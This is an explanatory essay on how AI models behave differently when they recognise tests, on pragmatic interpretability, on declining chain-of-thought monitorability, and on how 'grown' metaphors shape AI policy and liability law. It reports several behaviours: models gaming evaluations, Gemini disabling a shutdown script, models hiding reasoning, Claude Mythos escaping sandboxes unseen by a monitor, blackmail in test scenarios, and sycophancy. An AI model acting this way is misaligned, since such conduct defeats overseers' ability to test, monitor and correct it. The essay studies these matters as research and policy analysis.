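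### When the model recognises the test

Doctors can use a drug trial to predict how future patients will respond only if they can account for the effects of being in a trial, and if future patients resemble those who took part. Patients usually know they are in a trial, and some feel better because of it, so researchers give other patients a placebo and don't tell anyone who got what. But patients cannot deliberately suppress a side effect in their kidneys until the trial is over. Human bodies also change slowly enough that the early lithium studies are still relevant.

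The first assumption can fail for AI models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls tentative, with a task that tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures how agents behave. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

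Models that recognise tests do not always behave better in them. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. In the tests, a model working on a long task comes across a warning or restriction and has to decide how to respond. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

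Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated had no significant effect. Naming the correct purpose of the test raised their success rate substantially, and naming an incorrect one lowered it. This fits peralice's result, because the added line also revealed what the benchmark measured. Testers therefore can't assume that real behaviour is somewhat worse than test behaviour and correct for the difference, because the error can go in either direction.

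The second assumption, that the future will resemble the trial, is also weaker for AI. Every new model is more like a new drug than a new batch of an old one. Regulators require new trials for a new drug, and these take years, while developers release new models every few months. Even models with similar names can differ. Telling Fable 5.1 about a benchmark hardly matters, but a tester who assumed the same of Fable 5.2 would have been wrong.

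None of this shows that it is fair to demand an explanation of an AI system's internal mechanisms. Employers hire people even though people also behave better when they know someone is watching. But employers don't rely on the job interview alone. They also use references, surprise inspections, audits and the threat of punishment, and they have a lifetime's experience of what people are like. For AI, the closest substitutes are monitoring the model in everyday use and looking inside it.

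### The pragmatic turn

Some interpretability researchers have stopped trying to explain whole networks and now use their tools on problems like these. In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team that had lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had also given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. Instead, it would pick a practical goal that matters for safety, find a task on current models that tracks progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first.

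In their main example, Anthropic found before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. When Jack Lindsey's team computed a direction in the activations that represented awareness of being tested and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

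Both camps can cite this result as support. The researchers had to work inside the model because its behaviour alone had misled them. But they did not trace a circuit, and the best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, which is much closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better. The 8% figure also needs some caution, because subtracting a direction can have side effects, and Google DeepMind says it is hard to verify that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness of the test.

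In another case, the DeepMind team investigated a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the reasoning that the model wrote before acting, and it seemed to be confused by two conflicting instructions, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

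The team gives several reasons for abandoning the larger ambition. Sparse autoencoders still leave a substantial error that shows no sign of disappearing, and networks compensate for damage, which makes experiments harder to interpret. Current models also work through long, multi-step tasks, so there is much more to explain. The team doesn't rule out that complete reverse-engineering could succeed with more time, and regards it as one bet among several. According to Rob Wiblin's summary of a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the team, identifying 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time should help, as long as other techniques fill the gaps.

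Critics think the pragmatists may give up too much. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them, and that they might have worked on something else if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the approach "quietly broken" and objects to judging research by whether it improves a chosen measure.

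The examples of Newton and Darwin show that undirected research can lead to major discoveries, but not how often it does, since people forget the many theories that led nowhere. DeepMind's team allows some research driven by curiosity, but a project has to show promise within about two weeks. Lindsey told the team that he finds such tasks useful for checking a result at the end but less helpful along the way. His work on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating its situation as real use. The model then blackmailed people more often in the test scenarios, which nobody had set out to achieve.

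### Reasoning that nobody can read

The shutdown case was easy to solve because Gemini wrote out its reasoning. This text, which researchers call the chain of thought, is part of a model's behaviour, and people can read it without understanding the model's circuits. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended checking it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that this opportunity might be fragile.

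In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are in decline, some faster than expected. The Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models in the test could solve this way would take the student about 6 minutes.

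Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it in ordinary use.

AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach. A monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

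These results weaken the case for relying on behaviour alone, because the most informative kind of behaviour is becoming less informative. The trend may also be hard to stop. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found that models that predict text better after their initial training are also better at reasoning without writing it down. Developers would therefore have to give up some of that improvement in prediction or find another way to monitor their models.

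According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), monitoring is still useful, but other methods cannot yet fully replace readable reasoning. Researchers could instead read a model's activations, which it produces even when it writes nothing. But DeepMind's team says most existing interpretability techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps, which are the models AISI is most concerned about.

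## What does biological language do in public argument?

Most people who vote on AI laws will never look at a model's activations or test a model themselves, so they rely on other people's descriptions. One description that has spread from research into politics is that AI systems are grown rather than built, and people who agree on it have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

### One phrase, two policies

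Amodei uses the phrase to argue for urgent work on interpretability. He reasons that because nobody designed a model's mechanisms, nobody can predict whether it will deceive people or seek power. A deceitful model would hide its deceit, so he compares questioning it to looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. He wants something like a medical scan that would reliably find problems inside a model, and in April 2025 he said he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years. But he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

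He therefore asked companies, universities and scientists from other fields to put more effort into interpretability. He asked governments to make AI companies disclose their safety practices, but not to mandate scans yet, because it isn't clear what such a law would require. He also called for export controls to keep advanced chips from China. He thinks these controls could give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use to make the scan work before building the most powerful systems.

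The comparison with a plant helps to explain why a scan is needed. It doesn't show that a scan is possible, or that a country with a lead would use that lead to work on safety. Nor does it show that development has to continue, since a gardener can stop watering a plant. Amodei writes, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." His reason is rivalry between the United States and China, which would be just as good or bad a reason if engineers had chosen every weight by hand.

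Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, want the bus to stop. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a chapter called "Grown, Not Crafted", and argues that nobody should build superhuman AI with anything like today's methods. The argument has roughly five steps:

1. Developers cannot write a grown system's goals into it. They can only train it to behave in certain ways.
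2. Training a system to succeed at difficult tasks makes it pursue goals persistently.
3. Those goals will differ from the ones its developers wanted, much as people's goals differ from what evolution selected for.
4. A superhuman system could achieve almost any goal better by taking resources that people need to live.
5. People could not stop it, and would get no second attempt.

Growth matters mainly for the first step and partly for the third. Wheat is also grown and isn't dangerous, so the danger has to come from the other steps, which concern what a very capable system would want and be able to do. The fifth step turns an argument for caution into an argument for a ban. Engineers learned to make safer boilers and aircraft partly from accidents, and AI developers could do the same if every failure were survivable. Yudkowsky and Soares think the failure that matters will come only when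 a system is strong enough to win against humanity, and that no earlier test can fully reproduce that situation. They suggest an international treaty that would bar anyone from keeping more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without outside monitoring.

*We don't craft AI, we grow it* (Bhattacharya, 2025) repeats an example from Soares in which ChatGPT encourages the delusions of a user with signs of mania, although OpenAI had tried to stop it from flattering people. "They don't get what they trained for," Soares said. The example is fair evidence for the third step but little evidence for the fifth, because OpenAI could still notice the problem and change the model.

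### In Parliament and Congress

On 8 January 2026, Baroness Foster told the House of Lords that modern AI systems are "not built in a piece-by-piece fashion, like a machine, but grown". According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, she said this means that nobody understands them, including their developers. That is a stronger claim than Amodei's, and it doesn't follow from the systems being grown, since botanists understand a good deal about wheat. Developers also know a good deal about their models. In the same debate, Lord Goldsmith quoted Amodei as saying that people understand maybe 3% of how AI systems work, though nobody has defined what complete understanding would be.

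Lord Fairfax, who had asked for the debate, thanked ControlAI for help with his speech. ControlAI campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. Foster did not say where she had heard that AI is grown.

American politicians have made much the same case without the metaphor. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. In his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders argues that AI companies admit they don't fully understand their technology and are losing control of it. The announcement's examples include an incident at OpenAI in which more than 1,000 AI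 agents found a way onto the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of messages.

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place, and people who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that the regulator would be a Cabinet-level department. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, define superintelligence by what a system can do. The definition covers any system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that programmers had written line by line would therefore be illegal too. (The first half of the definition is so broad that regulators might have to decide whether existing models already meet it.)

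The 2026 International AI Safety Report also describes the unpredictability of AI models without a metaphor. In a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, it states that a model's new capabilities and behaviour are "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

An earlier Sanders bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) says the bill's findings quote Elon Musk's remark that AI is akin to "summoning the demon", a supernatural image rather than a biological one.

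### The decisions behind a grown system

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that people were dealing with "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused the company of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. But people who want more regulation than Sacks does also have reason to object to such language.

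For every trained model, people chose the text it learned from and whether to pay for it, hired workers to rate its answers, picked the rewards and approved its release. Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, cites an estimate that about 80% of the effort behind a machine-learning product is work on data. Much of this work is badly paid, and users rarely hear about it. Saying that a company plants a seed and something emerges leaves out these workers and the manager who decided to sell the result. Amodei does list some of the choices developers make in a footnote, but the decision to release a model is not among them.

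Bhattacharya, for example, writes that developers set out to grow a helpful assistant and that what emerged "also includes a sycophant". But OpenAI traced the flattery in GPT-4o partly to a reward that its staff had added. Bhattacharya also writes that responsibility "becomes diffuse" when an AI system causes harm, and asks whether it lies with researchers, engineers or users. Bender cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argued in 1996 that it is hard to hold anyone accountable for software because many people work on it, developers deny liability in their licences, everyone expects bugs, and the computer is easy to blame. Saying that a program grew makes the computer even easier to blame.

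In 2020 Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford named a related habit "enchanted determinism". People describe deep learning as magical and beyond scientific explanation, but accurate enough to reveal a stranger's identity, emotions or character. Treating it as inexplicable protects developers from questions about how their product works, and treating it as accurate gives the product authority over the people it classifies.

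Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, add that human-like descriptions encourage people to trust a program too much and to hold it, rather than the people who build and use it, responsible for what happens. They focus mostly on words such as "reasoning" and "hallucinating", but "creature" invites the same mistake. Such accounts can spread without companies promoting them. *Sandboxes and moats* (2026), a Making Science Public post, explains that nobody designed Anthropic's Claude Mythos to find security flaws and that the ability emerged from more general improvements, an explanation the post credits to Claude.

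Part of the critics' case fails. Bender finds it suspect when developers call their systems' abilities mysterious, because she thinks people should be able to understand what they have built, though researchers often can't explain how a network works even when they have all its weights. She also thinks claims about these abilities often rest on little more than test scores, but a machine-checked proof of an open conjecture is not an illusion created by fluent language. The charge about responsibility holds even if models are opaque, because a company can decide not to sell a model it can't explain.

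### Who answers for a horse?

The law already deals with people who grow, breed or keep things they don't fully understand, and it seldom excuses them for that reason. The difficulty for courts and legislators is choosing the right comparison for AI. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Maas, 2023) collects 55 analogies for AI and describes five stages at which they matter. Analogies can influence what engineers invent, what academics study, which problems politicians notice, which remedies they consider, and how courts apply the law.

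American law protects websites from liability for what their users post. If courts treat a chatbot like a search engine, its maker may get some of that protection when the chatbot produces false statements. If they treat the chatbot's output as new content, the maker may be liable. According to Maas's survey, people who call AI a black box draw attention to the lack of accountability, but may also play down the human decisions behind the system. Those who call it ordinary IT suggest that product safety rules are relevant. Maas recommends asking what each metaphor hides rather than looking for one correct metaphor.

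An owner can be liable for harm an animal causes even when nobody knows why the animal acted as it did. One night in 1996, some frightened horses broke out of a field in Devon and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car and the driver was badly hurt. Nobody found out what had scared them, and the trial judge decided that the owners had not been careless about the fence. In 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still held the owners liable, because horses are known to behave like this when they panic. The law is stricter for dangerous species such as tigers, whose keepers are liable for the harm they cause however careful the keepers were.

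Applied to AI, the rule for horses would make a company's liability depend on what it knew. A developer whose tests had shown that a model sometimes breaks out of its sandbox could not call an escape unforeseeable. The rule for tigers would suit models so dangerous that anyone who keeps one should pay for any harm it causes. But courts know what is normal for a horse because people have kept horses for thousands of years, while a new model may have been in use for only a few weeks.

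Food producers have to control bacterial contamination they can't see. They identify the points where it could occur, monitor those points, keep records and recall bad batches. Casar had this routine supervision in mind when he complained that advanced AI is less regulated than the average food truck. But when European countries agreed in 1985 that producers should pay for defective products even if they had not been negligent, they generally exempted unprocessed farm produce. They ended this exemption in 1999, after the mad cow disease crisis.

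Under the same European rules, a producer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. An AI company might try to use this defence. In 2001 an English court refused to apply it to blood infected with hepatitis C, because the blood service knew that some bags carried the virus, even though it had no way to tell which ones. The defence could fail for the same reason for AI companies that warn the public about hidden flaws in their models.

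In 1955, some polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California contained live virus. The company had grown the virus in monkey cells and failed to kill all of it. Ten people died. A jury later found that Cutter had not been negligent but still had to compensate the victims. Since 1986, American law has protected vaccine manufacturers from most such lawsuits and paid injured patients from a fund financed by a tax on each dose. In return, a vaccine has to pass trials before anyone can sell it, and the manufacturer must prepare it properly and warn of its risks. AI companies that wanted the same protection would find it hard to argue that they should not need a licence.

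Legislators can also limit what people grow in the first place. In a debate on 29 January 2026, recorded in Hansard, Lord Hunt recalled that Mary Warnock's committee had proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could not yet keep them alive that long. He wanted Britain to show similar foresight by seeking an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. The embryo rule works partly because an inspector can count days, but nobody has a comparably simple measure of how close a model is to superintelligence.

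### Do the words change people's minds?

Maas cites a 2011 experiment by Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky in which people read about crime in an imaginary city. More than 70% of those who read crime described as a beast proposed policing and punishment, compared with about 55% of those who read it described as a virus. The metaphor seemed to matter, but most readers in both groups still favoured policing and punishment. Another team later ran similar experiments and found no effect of the metaphor.

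Researchers have found similar effects for AI. In 2020 Pranav Khadpe and colleagues asked 260 people to work with a chatbot after reading a short metaphor for it. Some metaphors, such as a toddler, suggested low competence, and others suggested high competence. A hidden person wrote the chatbot's replies without knowing which metaphor the participant had seen. People who expected little rated the chatbot more highly afterwards and were more willing to use it again. In another of the team's studies, though, people were keener to try a chatbot if its metaphor suggested competence. A company that advertises its assistant as highly competent may therefore attract more customers but disappoint more of them.

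Even plain labels can affect how complex people think a system is and how much they trust it. Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) found this in two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, by describing the same decision-making systems with different terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence".

In 2020, after a portrait made with AI had sold for $432,500, Ziv Epstein and colleagues tested whether describing AI as an agent changes whom people hold responsible for the work. Some participants read about an AI system that an artist used as a tool, and others read about one that seemed to create the work itself. The second group assigned less responsibility to the artist and more to the technologist who had developed the system. This only partly supports the critics, because some of the responsibility taken from the artist went to the developer, whom critics such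 as Bender want to hold to account.

None of these experiments compared "grown" with "built". Researchers could do so by giving people the same account of a harmful chatbot, describing it as "grown" to some and "built" to others, and asking who should pay. Until someone does, critics who fear that "grown" excuses companies and campaigners who hope it alarms voters are both guessing.

### A library or a power grid

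Some researchers would drop the comparison with organisms. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues described large AI models as "cultural and social technologies", like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these help people use information that others have gathered. A price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a language model similarly summarises what millions of people have written. Asking a model a question is therefore more like consulting a library than talking to a mind.

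This picture draws attention back to the writers whose work went into the model, and it raises useful questions about who gets paid and whose views the summary leaves out. It is less helpful when a model acts, which a library can't do. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, broke out of a sandbox in AISI's tests. Markets are also an awkward example for anyone who wants to avoid growth metaphors, since economists have long admired them as an order that nobody designed.

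In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that both optimists and pessimists treat AI as if it were a separate species. They compare it instead to electricity, which took decades to change nearly everything because factories had to be rebuilt around it. They expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons and people to remain in control of it. They therefore argue that governments should focus on making society resilient to accidents and misuse, and avoid drastic measures such as restricting who may develop powerful models.

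Treating AI as a normal technology draws attention to companies and their customers, but it also makes it easy to take the companies' commercial aims for granted. The writer at Making Science Public points out that when investors speak of a company's "moat", meaning its lasting advantage over competitors, they present AI development as a race for market position. The comparison with electricity also depends on a forecast, because if AI spreads much faster than electricity did, or people find it harder to control, there will be less time to learn from accidents. Nobody can yet predict how a new model will behave in the way that electrical engineers can calculate, before laying a cable, how much current it will safely carry.
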